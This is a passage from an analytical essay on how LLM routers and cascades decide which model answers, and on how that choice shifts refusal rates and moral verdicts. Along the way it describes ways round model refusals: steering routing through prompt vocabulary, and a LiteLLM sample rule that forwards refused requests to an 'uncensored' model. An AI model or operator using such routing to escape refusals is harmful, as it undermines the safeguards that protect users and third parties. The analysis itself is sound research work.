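The RouteLLM routers sent GPT-4o, the more expensive model, sums like 15 − 62 and a request to join two words in JavaScript. The researchers looked most closely at the matrix-factorisation router. On MT-Bench, a set of test conversations with 20 prompts in each category, it sent GPT-4o all 20 maths prompts but only 4 of the writing prompts and 2 of the humanities prompts. On real chat logs, it sent GPT-4o 42 of 44 requests to debug code, 21 of 49 for how-to help and advice, and 9 of 41 for ideas. It sent GPT-4o about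 half of the prompts that contained personal information, such as health details or job applications.

A prompt's vocabulary could override these routing patterns. When the researchers added words about maths or coding to prompts on other subjects that had gone to the weak model, 98% of them switched to the strong one. The parent's moral question might therefore reach a different model if it were phrased as a request for "a Python script that forwards my son's messages to me". A cost setting can also move a whole subject to another model. When the researchers raised the threshold for using GPT-4o from 0.6 to 0.8, the share of maths prompts it received fell from 100% to zero.

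The results for harmful requests matter most for values. A router that chose at random would send half of these requests to the strong model, GPT-4o, but two of the RouteLLM routers sent it less than a tenth. Those routers were built only to save money, and they sent most harmful requests to the weak model, Mistral 7B, which generally complied with them more often than GPT-4o did.

It is uncertain why the router sent harmful requests to the weak model. Kassem and colleagues found that 45 of 48 harmful requests that went to the weak model closely resembled examples in the router's training data, which suggests that the router learned this routing from those examples. But in a 2025 preprint, they also wrote that the training examples nearest to the harmful requests mostly favoured the strong model, which would lead us to expect the router to send those requests to the strong model. The published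 version omits this finding.

These figures also rest on only 50 harmful prompts. The BERT router's 8% is 4 prompts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 19%. One chart in the paper shows 2% for the matrix-factorisation router instead of 4%, a difference of one prompt. The Llama router's 69.3% cannot be a share of 50 prompts, so either that test used a different number or the figure contains an error. In the chat logs, the matrix-factorisation router sent 24 of 39 prompts labelled as jailbreaks to GPT-4o, so it did not send everything risky to the weak model.

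All the models are old by now, and the two commercial routers handled harmful requests differently. The Llama router sent them to its strong model more than twice as often as it sent simple code. The Claude router rarely sent them to its strong model, but this probably matters less if the two Claude models refuse similar requests, as the later Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 do.

Requests for help with a crime are also a poor substitute for moral dilemmas. The humanities prompts and the requests for advice come closer, and both leaned toward the weak model, though the advice requests did so only slightly. A router of this type would probably send the parent's question there too, and would probably send a distressed user who writes in everyday language to the weak model more often than a programmer with a bug, but none of these studies tested this guess. Wang and colleagues' newer comparison covers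 coding, maths, office work and similar tasks, but has no category for moral advice or emotional support.

Some researchers now want router scores to account for safety. Moslem and Kelleher point out that a score that blends errors and cost cannot distinguish an expensive but safe mistake from a cheap and wrong one. Paying GPT-4o to refuse a harmless-looking fraud request could score about the same as letting Mistral answer it. *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing* (2026) includes security in its definition of quality and tests routers that choose among 12 open-weight models, using a set of queries that includes toxic, biased and harmful ones. The paper cautions that its own router does not guarantee safety. Security tests of this kind do not cover ordinary moral disagreement.

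### Calculating the values users receive

An operator usually knows how much traffic each model handles, and may know how often each model refuses. Those two facts are not enough to work out what users get. Suppose that a router sends 70% of all traffic to its weak model, but 96% of risky requests. The weak model refuses 40% of risky requests and the strong model refuses 90%. These numbers are invented, apart from the 96%, which matches the matrix-factorisation router. The traffic shares suggest a refusal rate of

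$$0.70 \times 0.40 + 0.30 \times 0.90 = 0.55$$

while users actually get

$$0.96 \times 0.40 + 0.04 \times 0.90 = 0.42$$

Out of 10,000 risky requests, 1,300 more receive an answer than the operator would expect.

The general rule needs three quantities for each query $q$: the chance $p(q)$ that the router picks the strong model, and the chances $s(q)$ and $w(q)$ that the strong and weak models would refuse. Averaged over all queries, the refusal rate that users experience is

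$$\underbrace{E[w] + E[p]\,E[s-w]}_{\text{what traffic shares suggest}} \;+\; \operatorname{Cov}(p,\; s-w)$$

where $E$ is an average and the last term is a covariance. The covariance is negative when the router avoids the strong model on the very queries where the strong model is stricter, and positive when it prefers the strong model there. If 1% of a million queries are risky and neither model refuses anything else, the first part of the formula gives 5,500 refusals and the covariance removes 1,300. The values that users receive therefore depend on how routing and behaviour vary together across queries. The same formula works for anything an evaluator can count, such as how often an answer takes the parent's side or opens with sympathy.

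Sorting by topic can also make a service stricter than each model's share of traffic would suggest. In RefusalBench, GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the harmless protein-design prompts and GPT-5.4 Mini refused 4.3%. If a router sent 30% of its traffic to GPT-5.5, including all biology questions because they look technical, and the rest to GPT-5.4 Mini, biologists with harmless questions would be refused 58% of the time at these rates. Averaging the two models' refusal rates by their share of traffic would give an estimate of only 20%.

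Even the 42% in the first example is an approximation, because it assumes that the few risky requests sent to the strong model are typical. If the strong model answered all of them and the weak model would have refused them all, the total would be 36%. In the opposite case, it would be 44%. To get the real number, an operator has to send test questions through the router and count the refusals.

The covariance disappears if the router ignores the query. A router that picked the strong model at random 30% of the time would produce exactly the 55% that the traffic shares suggest. In Wang and colleagues' tests, choosing at random between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5, at the same average cost as the commercial router, beat 13 of the 14 router settings on accuracy. It statistically tied with the last, a router the researchers had fitted to their own training data. However, random routing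 could give the same parent permission one day and a lecture the next.

### Dialect and language

Two people can also ask the same thing in different words and be sent to different models. Koul (2026), in *Register Bias in Complexity-Based Large Language Model Routing*, examined routers that treat short queries as easy. Koul divided standard English questions into three equal bands by length, assigned each band to a weaker or stronger model, then applied the same rule to other versions of the questions.

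African American English and the English of many second-language writers often leave out small grammatical words. "When did the show air" becomes "when the show air", which is shorter and so looks simpler to the router. Of 279 questions that a program had rewritten in African American English, 68 moved to a weaker model and 42 to a stronger one. For Indian English the numbers were 101 and 34. Koul also used 37,704 real sentences by learners of English, each paired with a corrected version. The learner's version went to a weaker model than the corrected version 1,272 times and to a stronger one 474 times. In more than 95% of the pairs, both versions went to the same model. Measures of complexity other than length gave inconsistent results. One readability formula rated the learners' sentences as more difficult because missing punctuation made them look longer.

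Koul found that sending questions to weaker models caused no significant loss of accuracy. Most of the harm came from the models themselves. Claude Opus, the strongest, answered 60% of the standard English questions correctly, but 52% of those in African American English and 48% of those in Indian English. Koul did not measure refusals or tone. But two of the three models came from Meta and one from Anthropic, so dropping an auxiliary verb could send a user to a model with another company's standard of conduct, even where accuracy held up. Koul built these routers for the audit, so it is unknown how many commercial routers rely this heavily on length.

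Differences between languages do not follow a simple pattern. In *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested two-model cascades in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu on three kinds of multiple-choice task, using three families of small open models. When a cascade sent its larger model the half of all questions on which its smaller model was least confident, the gap between the languages with the highest and lowest shares of questions sent ranged from 3 to 30 percentage points.

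English questions reached the larger model least often in five of nine comparisons, Bangla questions in three, and Urdu questions in one. On average, 44% of English questions reached it, against 51% to 53% for the other languages. Giving every language the same quota removed the gap, and in seven of the nine comparisons it made no significant difference to overall accuracy. If the larger model refused more often, a single confidence threshold would produce different refusal rates by language without anyone choosing them.

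A router can give different groups of users answers of similar quality while relying on different models. *HyDRA* (2026) describes a router tested on traffic from GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. The router achieved between 80.1% and 80.9% of an ideal router's quality in each of four language groups, but its cost savings ranged from 31.5% in Portuguese to 44.3% in Chinese. Cheaper models may have handled more of the Chinese traffic, although differences in query and answer length could also explain some of the gap.

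### When one model takes nearly everything

A question's topic matters less when the budget is generous, because routers can then send nearly every question to the most expensive model. This is the extreme form of the drift mentioned earlier, which researchers call routing collapse. *When LLM Routers Overpay* (Lai, Chen and Ye, 2026) demonstrated it on RouterBench, a dataset with recorded answers and costs for 11 models. As the budget rose, several routers came close to calling GPT-4 for every query. An ideal router that knew every result in advance and chose the cheapest model when results tied would have used GPT-4 for less than 20% of them.

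Ties are very common in this dataset. For 94.7% of queries, at least two models at different prices gave equally good answers. Random errors in a router's predictions should favour the cheaper model about as often as the expensive one, which Lai and colleagues confirmed by adding random noise to the scores. To find what tips the balance, they split the score that a router gives model $i$ on query $x$ into two parts:

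$$S_i(x) = \bar{S}_i + r_i(x)$$

Here $\bar{S}_i$ is the model's average score over all queries and $r_i(x)$ is the adjustment for query $x$. When two models were equally good on a query, three common types of router preferred the expensive one 79% to 98% of the time. They preferred the expensive model 93% to 99% of the time when using only the averages, and 46% to 49% of the time when using only the adjustments. The routers had mostly learned which model is best in general, and they applied that even to queries that both models handled equally well.

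Other studies found similar patterns. Lu and colleagues report that routers choose the top-ranked model far more often than any other, and at nearly the same rate on hard queries as on all queries. When Kassem and colleagues gave a router five models to choose from, it sent most queries to GPT-4o. *RouterArena* (2025), a comparison of 12 routers, concluded that current routers use cheap models too little. But Wang and colleagues found that many commercial routers spread their queries over many models, and one of them, Orca, split each benchmark among dozens.

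When a router collapses completely, it makes the same choice every time, so the covariance is zero. Users then get the strong model's norms on every subject, even if the operator lists 11 models. A change of budget can abruptly shift whole topics to cheaper models, which have their own patterns of refusal.

Lai and colleagues' remedy is EquiRouter, which they train to rank the better model first and, when two models are about equally good, the cheaper one. This saves money on arithmetic without any loss of quality, but on a question like the parent's, it could replace the expensive model's answer about a teenager's privacy with a cheaper model's answer that reflects different values.

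## How cascades treat refusals and moral verdicts

A cascade first gets a draft from its cheapest model, then uses a confidence test to determine whether the user receives that draft, even if it is a refusal or a moral verdict. Engineers built these tests to catch wrong answers, and it isn't obvious how they should score a refusal.

### From a draft to a decision

*FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) introduced one of the first cascades for commercial models. In one task, the cascade reads a financial headline and works out which way the price of gold was moving. The cheapest model, GPT-J, answers first. A small language model, trained on labelled examples to predict whether an answer is correct, scores GPT-J's answer from 0 to 1. If the score is above 0.96, the cascade returns the answer. Otherwise the headline goes to J1-L, whose answer needs to score only 0.37. If that answer also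 scores too low, the headline goes to GPT-4, whose answer is final.

An optimiser chose the models, their order and both thresholds to get the most correct answers within a fixed budget. The second threshold is presumably so low because rejecting J1-L's answer means paying for GPT-4. The cascade cost 80% less than GPT-4 alone and was about 1.5 points more accurate, because the cheaper models got some headlines right that GPT-4 got wrong. The other two tasks, spotting sentences that overrule earlier court cases and answering questions about a passage, also have right answers.

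In *AutoMix*, Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023) had the weak model check its own draft against a passage. In their example, the passage dates a Chinese emperor's first cup of tea to about 2737 BC, and Llama 2 13B answers "1990". The same model then gets the passage, the question and its own answer, judges whether the answer is correct, and rejects it. AutoMix repeats this check several times and uses the share of favourable results as its confidence score. A more elaborate version learns from as few as 50 examples how far to trust the checks. It can also avoid escalating a query that no model seems able to answer.

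A current design needs neither a trained scorer nor a passage. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, had a weak model answer each question $k$ times, then grouped the answers that meant the same thing. If a share $p_c$ of the answers falls into group $c$, the uncertainty score is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln k}\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

which is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when no two do. High scores escalate. On school maths problems, a question that the weak model got wrong scored higher than one it got right about 87% of the time. On a set of artificial sums, however, a simple rule based on the number of digits and operations predicted errors just as well.

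Repeated sampling also costs money. If a cascade samples the weak model $k$ times per query, the strong model costs $\gamma$ times as much per answer, and a share $r$ of queries escalates, the cascade is cheaper than always using the strong model only when $\gamma > k/(1-r)$. GPT-6 Sol costs twenty times as much as Luna, so a cascade that takes ten samples per query saves money only if fewer than half the queries escalate.

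### How different tests rate a refusal

A scorer like FrugalGPT's would probably give refusals low scores, because it learns from answers marked right or wrong and a refusal doesn't match the answer key. It would learn the same thing from ordinary evaluation records. In Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing framework, a refusal typically scores zero and looks the same as a failed attempt, according to Inspect's *Fallbacks*. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which measures confidence on four-option questions, counts a refusal as 25% confidence, the level of a random guess. A cascade that used this convention would escalate every refusal if its threshold were above 25%.

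Tests based on a model's own token probabilities probably have the opposite effect. The entropy of a model's next-token distribution is low when one token is far more likely than the rest. In *Safety Instincts*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested four small open models on 1,000 jailbreak attempts. Average entropy per token ranged from 0.48 to 0.91 for safe refusals and from 1.02 to 1.41 for harmful answers. The researchers suggest that safety training concentrates a model's probabilities on a few refusal templates.

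A cascade that accepts low-entropy drafts would therefore tend to keep refusals and escalate harmful answers that a jailbreak had drawn from the weak model. If the strong model is stricter, it might then refuse. The cascade could then be stricter than its weak model, even without a rule about harm. But Shen and colleagues compared refusals with harmful answers, not with ordinary helpful ones, and the scores for refusals and harmful answers overlapped considerably.

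Tests of agreement between samples will probably accept most refusals too, because models mostly refuse the same prompts each time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) repeated prompts with different random seeds. Depending on the model, 5% to 12% of prompts produced both refusals and answers at the least random setting, and 12% to 24% did so at a more random one. When a model refuses ten times out of ten, Pishehvar and colleagues' score is 0 and the cascade stops. Even if the model refuses five times and gives equivalent answers the other five, the score is $\ln 2/\ln 10 = 0.30$, so the query escalates only if the threshold is lower.

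Checking agreement between different models can have the reverse effect. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) describes a cascade that escalates according to how much several models agree. If one refuses and the others answer, that disagreement can send the question to the strong model.

An operator could instead score drafts with a reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer. How the cascade treats refusals would then depend on the reward model. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) compared five reward models and GPT-4o on replies that ranged from flat refusal to full help. On requests that looked harmful, two of the reward models ranked full help first whatever the user's motive, while the other scorers ranked it lower. In the same study, 480 people rated replies. Among replies that stopped short of full help, they most liked partial help, meaning general information without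 specifics they could act on. The scorers often ranked partial help last, so a cascade that used one of them might reject the compromise users preferred.

Some commercial services are designed to treat refusals as failures. A developer can give OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, a list of models to try in order. If a moderation filter blocks the request at one model, OpenRouter sends it to the next, according to its *Model Fallbacks*. This rule would normally miss a refusal that the model itself writes, because it arrives as ordinary text. The documentation for LiteLLM, a similar tool, includes a sample rule that looks for a refusal phrase and, if it finds one, passes the request to an "uncensored" model.

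No study appears to have measured how many refusals a working cascade accepts. The effects described for each confidence test are predictions based on how refusals score on their own.

### Three models that refuse 60%, 30% and 10%

An invented example shows how much this choice can matter. Suppose a cascade calls models A, B and C in that order and accepts any answer that isn't a refusal. The models refuse 60%, 30% and 10% of a certain type of request.

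If the cascade also accepts refusals, it always returns A's draft and never runs B or C. The refusal rate is then 60%, and the cheapest model's norms apply to every user.

If every refusal escalates, the user gets a refusal only when all three models refuse. The rate then depends on how far their refusals overlap. Suppose that they are nested, so that B refuses everything C refuses, and A refuses everything B refuses. The final refusal rate is then C's, 10%. If the models refuse independently of one another, it is

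$$0.6 \times 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.018$$

or 1.8%. For 1,000 requests, the results are:

| | Accept the first refusal | Escalate refusals, nested | Escalate refusals, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A answers | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| B answers | 0 | 300 | 420 |
| C answers | 0 | 200 | 162 |
| Refused | 600 | 100 | 18 |
| Model calls | 1,000 | 1,900 | 1,780 |

A cascade that escalates every refusal refuses a request only if all its models do, so its refusal rate can't exceed that of its most lenient model. In a cascade of three models, the rate is zero if all three never refuse the same request. Adding a fourth model, even a very strict one, can only lower the rate or leave it unchanged.

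Real models' refusals probably overlap more than independent models' would, since companies have similar ideas of what is dangerous. But this may not hold in a pool from several companies. In RefusalBench, DeepSeek R1's refusals correlated negatively with those of every Claude model. A cascade of two such models could refuse less often than if their refusals were independent.

Most confidence tests would accept some refusals and reject others. If the test accepts half of them at random, the cascade refuses 40% of requests in the nested case and 35% in the independent case. To predict the cascade's refusal rate, an operator needs to know how the test treats refusals as well as how often each model refuses.

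The order of the models matters most when the cascade accepts a refusal as the final answer. If C is the cheapest and goes first, the refusal rate falls from 60% to 10%. This order may be more realistic for OpenAI and Google, whose cheaper models refused less in RefusalBench. If every refusal escalates, the order changes the cost and which model answers, but not the refusal rate.

Zellinger, Liu and Thomson (2025), in *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*, added the option to abstain early. Their cascade passes a query to a larger model when the current model's confidence is low, but gives no answer when it is very low. When a small model has low confidence, a large one often does too, so stopping early avoids paying for a model that would probably also abstain. On average across six benchmarks, early abstention cut costs by 13.0% and errors by 5.0%, while abstentions rose by 4.1%.

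Their method handles uncertainty, not refusals on policy grounds, but a cascade could treat a refusal as uncertainty. If the operator scored refusals at 25% confidence and set the cascade to abstain below 30%, every refusal by A would end the query. The refusal rate would be 60% again, even though the scorer had rated refusals as bad answers.

### Confidence when there is no right answer

Suppose a cascade samples its weak model ten times on whether the parent may secretly read the son's messages, and it answers yes every time. The uncertainty score is 0, so the cascade stops. The strong model might have answered no all ten times, which would also score 0. The score measures how consistent a model's answers are, and the parent gets the weak model's verdict because the cascade runs that model first.

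*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also distinguishes how strongly a model favours its answer from whether that answer is correct. Agreement between samples measures the first, and is useful because it tends to track the second. Even on questions with right answers, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found a positive correlation of no more than 0.6 between agreement and correctness in every combination of model and benchmark it examined. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer was wrong on 48% of the questions where at least 80% of its samples agreed.

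Asking a model how confident it is may work even worse. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, found that four families of open models reported the highest confidence when they were making things up. Varangot-Reille and colleagues cite a study in which routing on stated confidence did no better than random routing.

On science questions, an engineer can discover such errors and adjust the threshold. According to Pishehvar and colleagues, an escalation score might predict that the weak model is wrong, that the strong model is right, or both. Nobody can compute any of these for the parent's question without first deciding what a parent may do.

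The available studies of moral questions suggest that models' answers are firmer than public opinion. Sauter and Schirmer measured how much of the probability on their dilemmas lay near an even split between breaking and keeping the rule, and found 0.6 for people and at most 0.2 for the Claude 4.5 and GPT models. They call this overconfidence, and it appeared even where a model's preference differed from the human consensus. But an even split among 132 people may consist of individuals who are each quite sure, so the result is better evidence that the models lack the public's range of opinion than that they are more certain than any one person. If a cascade used one of these models first, an agreement test would probably accept most of its verdicts.

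Clear moral cases are a poor test of such a cascade. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) found that models' judgments of everyday dilemmas align closely with people's when people largely agree. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which compares how models and people allocate scarce resources, shows that a model can look aligned in clear cases and differ sharply from people in contested ones. If an operator tested a cascade on questions that most people answer the same way, the weak and strong models might both do well, and the results would reveal little about the parent's question.

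A confidence test can also hide the weak model's hesitation from users. Suppose the weak model's ten samples split six to four on the parent's question. The uncertainty score is 0.29, so with a threshold of 0.2 the question escalates to the strong model. If the strong model gives a firm verdict, the parent doesn't learn that the weak model's answers were split. A weak model that presents both sides every time could avoid escalation, because its samples would agree in meaning. But Pishehvar and colleagues compare short answers extracted from the full replies, and a balanced discussion is hard to reduce to a yes or a no.

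A cascade can also route judgments between models. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a cheap judging model's verdict stands if its confidence is high enough. Otherwise the cascade uses the verdict of a stronger judge, which doesn't receive the first one. The confidence threshold comes from a small set of labelled examples, about 100 in one case, on which the cascade must do almost as well as the stronger judge alone. An operator could set a threshold for moral verdicts in the same way, but it would depend on the values of whoever labelled the examples.

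None of these studies ran moral questions through a cascade, so how often a weak model's verdict would survive is unknown.

### What the conformal routing gate guarantees

Uddin and Bauer (2026), in *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, offer a formal limit on how often saving money leads to a worse answer. Their gate is a router, because it uses only the query. It chooses between Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-4, which costs 24.5 times as much. They define a violation as a query that Mixtral gets wrong and GPT-4 gets right. If $V$ is the share of violations among the queries sent to Mixtral, the guarantee is

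$$P(V > \alpha) \le \delta$$

With $\alpha = 0.20$ and $\delta = 0.10$, the calibration procedure has at most a 10% chance of choosing a threshold at which more than 20% of Mixtral's queries are violations.

Uddin and Bauer set the threshold using a calibration set of queries that both models have already answered. A simple classifier scores how safe it would be to send each query to Mixtral. For each possible threshold, they count the violations among the queries that score above it and calculate an upper confidence limit on the true violation rate. They then choose the lowest threshold whose limit is no more than $\alpha$. For example, 180 violations in 1,000 queries give a limit of about 19.7%, which is low enough for $\alpha = 0.20$. With only 100 queries, the same rate gives a limit of about 24%, so the threshold would be rejected.

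The method kept violations under the limit on both benchmarks. On school maths problems, with a 30% limit, the gate sent 36.7% of queries to Mixtral, and 28.0% of those were violations. A threshold tuned in the usual way sent 59.6%, and 31.7% of those were violations, which exceeded the limit. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with a 20% limit, the gate sent 90.3% of queries to Mixtral, kept violations to 19.1% and cut costs by 87%. These results come from a single split of the data. The guarantee also depends on violations becoming rarer as the threshold rises, which was true at more than 99% of steps but not all.

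"Safety" in the paper's title refers only to correctness. A query counts as safe if both models get it wrong, because GPT-4 would have done no better. This includes a harmless question that both models refuse, if the benchmark marks refusals as wrong. The parent's question has no answer key, so it can't be included in the calibration set.

The limit applies to the total number of violations, not to each kind of query. If the gate sends 1,000 queries to Mixtral with a 20% limit, the limit allows 200 violations. If 20 of those queries are about medical ethics, all 20 could be violations. The guarantee also assumes that new queries resemble the calibration data, so it may fail if a homework service starts to attract people who want personal advice.

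An operator could redefine a violation to cover some values, for instance by counting each harmless request that Mixtral refuses and GPT-4 answers. The operator would collect both models' replies to a sample of real traffic, label them and run the same calibration. This would limit one kind of over-refusal, but someone would first have to decide which requests are harmless. It would not limit differences in tone or in what the two models tell a parent about a teenager's privacy.

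## Why a router trained on preferences works as a reward model

An operator without an answer key can train a router on preference data, which consists of records of which of two answers a person or a judging model preferred. AI companies use the same kind of data to build reward models, which score answers, and then train chatbots to write answers that score well. The router learns a similar score, but for models instead of answers. By sending each query to the model with the highest score, it shifts the answers users get toward what the raters preferred, without changing the models themselves.

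### RouteLLM, Zooter and Prompt-to-Leaderboard

RouteLLM's data came mainly from Chatbot Arena, a website (now called Arena) where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one or declare a tie. Ong and colleagues started with 80,000 of these votes. They kept each query and the result of its vote but left out the answers. If a visitor asked how to read a teenager's messages, got one refusal and one set of instructions, and voted for the instructions, the training record would contain only the question and the winner, not the fact that the other model had refused.

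Fewer than 0.1% of the votes, on average, compared any given pair of models, which is too few to learn from. The researchers therefore sorted the models into ten tiers by their place on the site's leaderboard, and treated the top two tiers as strong and the third as weak. They then chose the router's parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded results as likely as possible:

$$\max_\theta \sum_{(q,\,\text{result})} \log P_\theta(\text{result} \mid q)$$

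They tried four designs. The matrix-factorisation router gives each model $M$ a score $\delta(M,q)$ on each query and turns the gap between two scores into a chance of winning:

$$P(M \text{ beats } M' \mid q) = \sigma\big(\delta(M,q) - \delta(M',q)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Ong and colleagues describe $\delta(M,q)$ as the quality of the model's answer to the query, although the router never receives an answer. Another of their designs recalculates scores for each query, giving a vote on a nearly identical past query about ten times the weight of a vote on an unrelated one.

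Trained on human votes alone, the matrix-factorisation router did only slightly better than random routing. On MT-Bench, it had to send 74% of queries to GPT-4 to recover 80% of the quality gap between GPT-4 and the weak model, Mixtral 8x7B, while random routing needed 78%. The researchers then paid about $700 for some 120,000 more comparisons judged by GPT-4, and the router's figure fell to 31%. GPT-4 had supplied nearly two-thirds of the training comparisons, so the improved router reflected GPT-4's judgments as well as people's. A model also graded the MT-Bench answers, so some of the improvement may come from the training and benchmark judges favouring similar answers.

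Zooter, a router from the Chinese company Alibaba, learns from a reward model instead of votes. Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Routing to the Expert*, had six open models with 13 billion parameters each answer 47,986 queries. A reward model called QwenRM scored every answer, and the researchers converted the six scores $r_1, \dots, r_6$ for each query into shares that add up to 1:

$$\text{share}_i = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}$$

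With three models and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the shares would be 67%, 24% and 9%. The researchers then trained a small text classifier to predict the shares from the query alone. In use, the classifier picks the model with the largest predicted share.

Scores for single answers are noisy, so the researchers blended them with the average scores for queries on the same topics. The best blend gave the topic averages 70% of the weight. Topic averages alone worked better than individual scores alone, another sign that much of what a router can learn is how well each model does on each topic. Ong and colleagues object that Zooter can inherit the biases of its reward model, but their own router can similarly inherit GPT-4's biases when GPT-4 labels most of its data.

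Prompt-to-Leaderboard, which researchers at Chatbot Arena developed in 2025, produces a separate ranking of models for every prompt. An ordinary leaderboard for one narrow subject takes a great many votes. A stable ranking for questions about SQL, a database language, needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes on SQL, and the site would have to collect about a million votes in total to get them. Prompt-to-Leaderboard avoids this by training a language model to read a prompt and output one score $\theta_m(q)$ for each model $m$. These are scores in a Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns pairwise wins into a score per model:

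$$P(i \text{ beats } j \mid q) = \sigma\big(\theta_i(q) - \theta_j(q)\big)$$

Equal scores mean even odds, and a gap of 1.4 means that the higher-scoring model should win about 80% of the time.

To route under a cost limit, the method solves a linear programme, which finds the best value of a weighted sum subject to limits that are also weighted sums. Let $w_m(q)$ be model $m$'s predicted win rate against a chosen mix of opponents, $c_m$ its cost, and $\pi_m$ the probability of sending it the prompt. The router chooses the probabilities to

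$$\text{maximise } \sum_m \pi_m\, w_m(q) \quad \text{subject to } \sum_m \pi_m c_m \le C, \quad \sum_m \pi_m = 1, \quad \pi_m \ge 0$$

For example, suppose one model wins 60% of comparisons and costs 1 cent, another wins 50% and costs 0.2 cents, and the average cost can't exceed 0.6 cents. The best policy is to pick between them at random with equal probability, which gives a win rate of 55%.

### From a score on answers to a score on models

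All three methods score models, so relating them to a reward model, which scores answers, requires some assumptions. Assume for now that all voters have the same preferences. Let $r(q,a)$ be the reward of answer $a$ to query $q$, and assume that votes between two answers follow the Bradley-Terry formula, so $a$ beats $b$ with probability $\sigma(r(q,a) - r(q,b))$.

A model can answer the same query in many ways. Its average reward on a query is

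$$R_m(q) = E\big[r(q, A_m)\big]$$

where $A_m$ is an answer drawn at random from model $m$. The router's training records contain the query, the two models and the winner, but not the answers. The most it can learn is therefore how often one model beats the other over all the answers they might give:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j \mid q) = E\big[\sigma\big(r(q,A_i) - r(q,A_j)\big)\big] \approx \sigma\big(R_i(q) - R_j(q)\big)$$

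The approximation is good when each model's answers to the query earn similar rewards. A router that fits scores to these win rates will then find gaps close to the gaps in average reward. If it ignores cost, it sends the query to

$$m^*(q) = \arg\max_m R_m(q)$$

which is the model whose answers voters would like best on average.

Zooter arrives at a reward model more directly. The logarithm of the ratio between two models' shares equals the gap between their reward scores, so a classifier that predicts the shares has learned the gaps.

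The usual way to train a chatbot on human feedback has the same goal. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) describes how a company first trains a reward model to approximate users' preferences. The company then adjusts the chatbot's parameters to maximise the average reward of its answers, often with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The router also maximises average reward, but it can only choose among existing models.

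RouteLLM fits this account less closely than the other two because its routers learned about tiers of models, strong and weak, rather than individual models. Ong and colleagues used the routers, without retraining, to choose between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet, and between two sizes of Llama 3.1. None of these models was in the training data, yet the routers worked about as well as before. They must have learned which queries tend to benefit from a stronger model. They could not have learned whether Claude 3 Opus refuses more than Claude 3 Sonnet, so their scores approximate the reward of a typical strong or weak model.

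### How a preference against refusals becomes a rule

An invented example shows what this does to a model's norms. Two models write equally good answers to a certain type of prompt, but the cautious one refuses 60% of the time and the permissive one 5%. When one model refuses and the other answers, the refusal loses 80% of the votes. When both answer or both refuse, the votes split evenly. If the models refuse independently of each other, the comparisons come out as follows:

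| Cautious model | Permissive model | Share of comparisons | Permissive model wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | Answers | 38% | 50% |
| Refuses | Answers | 57% | 80% |
| Answers | Refuses | 2% | 20% |
| Refuses | Refuses | 3% | 50% |

Overall, the permissive model wins

$$0.38 \times 0.5 + 0.57 \times 0.8 + 0.02 \times 0.2 + 0.03 \times 0.5 = 0.665$$

or 66.5% of comparisons. The average rewards predict nearly the same figure. Losing 80% of votes puts a refusal $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ below an answer, so the models' average rewards differ by $0.55 \times 1.39 = 0.76$, which corresponds to a win rate of 68%.

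If an operator split these prompts evenly between the models, users would get a refusal 32.5% of the time. A router that gave each model a share of the prompts equal to its win rate would lower this to 23%. But a preference-trained router with no cost limit sends every prompt of this type to the model with the higher score, which lowers refusals to 5%. When a refusal was compared with an answer, a fifth of the votes went to the refusal, but those votes have no effect on the outcome.

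The size of the majority hardly matters. If refusals lost only 51% of votes against answers, the permissive model would win about 50.5% of comparisons, and a router with accurate estimates would still send it every prompt. The method does not inherently favour permissive models. If refusals won 80% of those votes, the router would send every prompt to the cautious model, and the refusal rate would be 60%.

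To regain this traffic by writing better answers, the cautious model would have to win more than 93% of the comparisons in which both models answer, because it loses so many votes when it refuses. The obvious alternative for a company losing traffic this way is to make its model refuse less.

A cost threshold can reverse the result. If the permissive model is the strong one, the router uses it only when its chance of winning meets the threshold. Raising that threshold from 0.65 to 0.70 moves all these prompts from the permissive model to the cautious one and increases the refusal rate from 5% to 60%.

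### Where a model's score differs from its average reward

The derivation is weakest for models with very uneven answers. Suppose one model always earns a reward of 0, while another earns −1 on 90% of its answers and 20 on the other 10%. The uneven model has the higher average reward, 1.1, but wins only 34% of votes. A router trained on votes would therefore choose the steady model, while one trained on average rewards would choose the uneven one.

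Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, give a condition under which this can't happen. If both models' rewards stay close to their averages, with a spread of at most $s$ in a technical sense similar to a standard deviation, then the model with the higher average wins with probability of at least

$$1 - e^{-(R_1 - R_0)^2 / 4s^2}$$

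When the gap between the averages is three times the spread, the better model wins at least 89% of the time. When the gap equals the spread, the formula guarantees only 22%, which is too low to help choose a model. The guarantee is therefore least helpful for closely matched models, where a difference in values is most likely to decide the vote.

Variation in answer quality also makes the gaps between models look smaller. A gap of 2 in average reward should produce a win rate of 88%. If the gap between individual answers varies around that average with a standard deviation of 2, the win rate drops to about 78%, and the router estimates a gap of about 1.25. The better model still ranks first, but a router that weighs score against cost will be less likely to choose it if it costs more.

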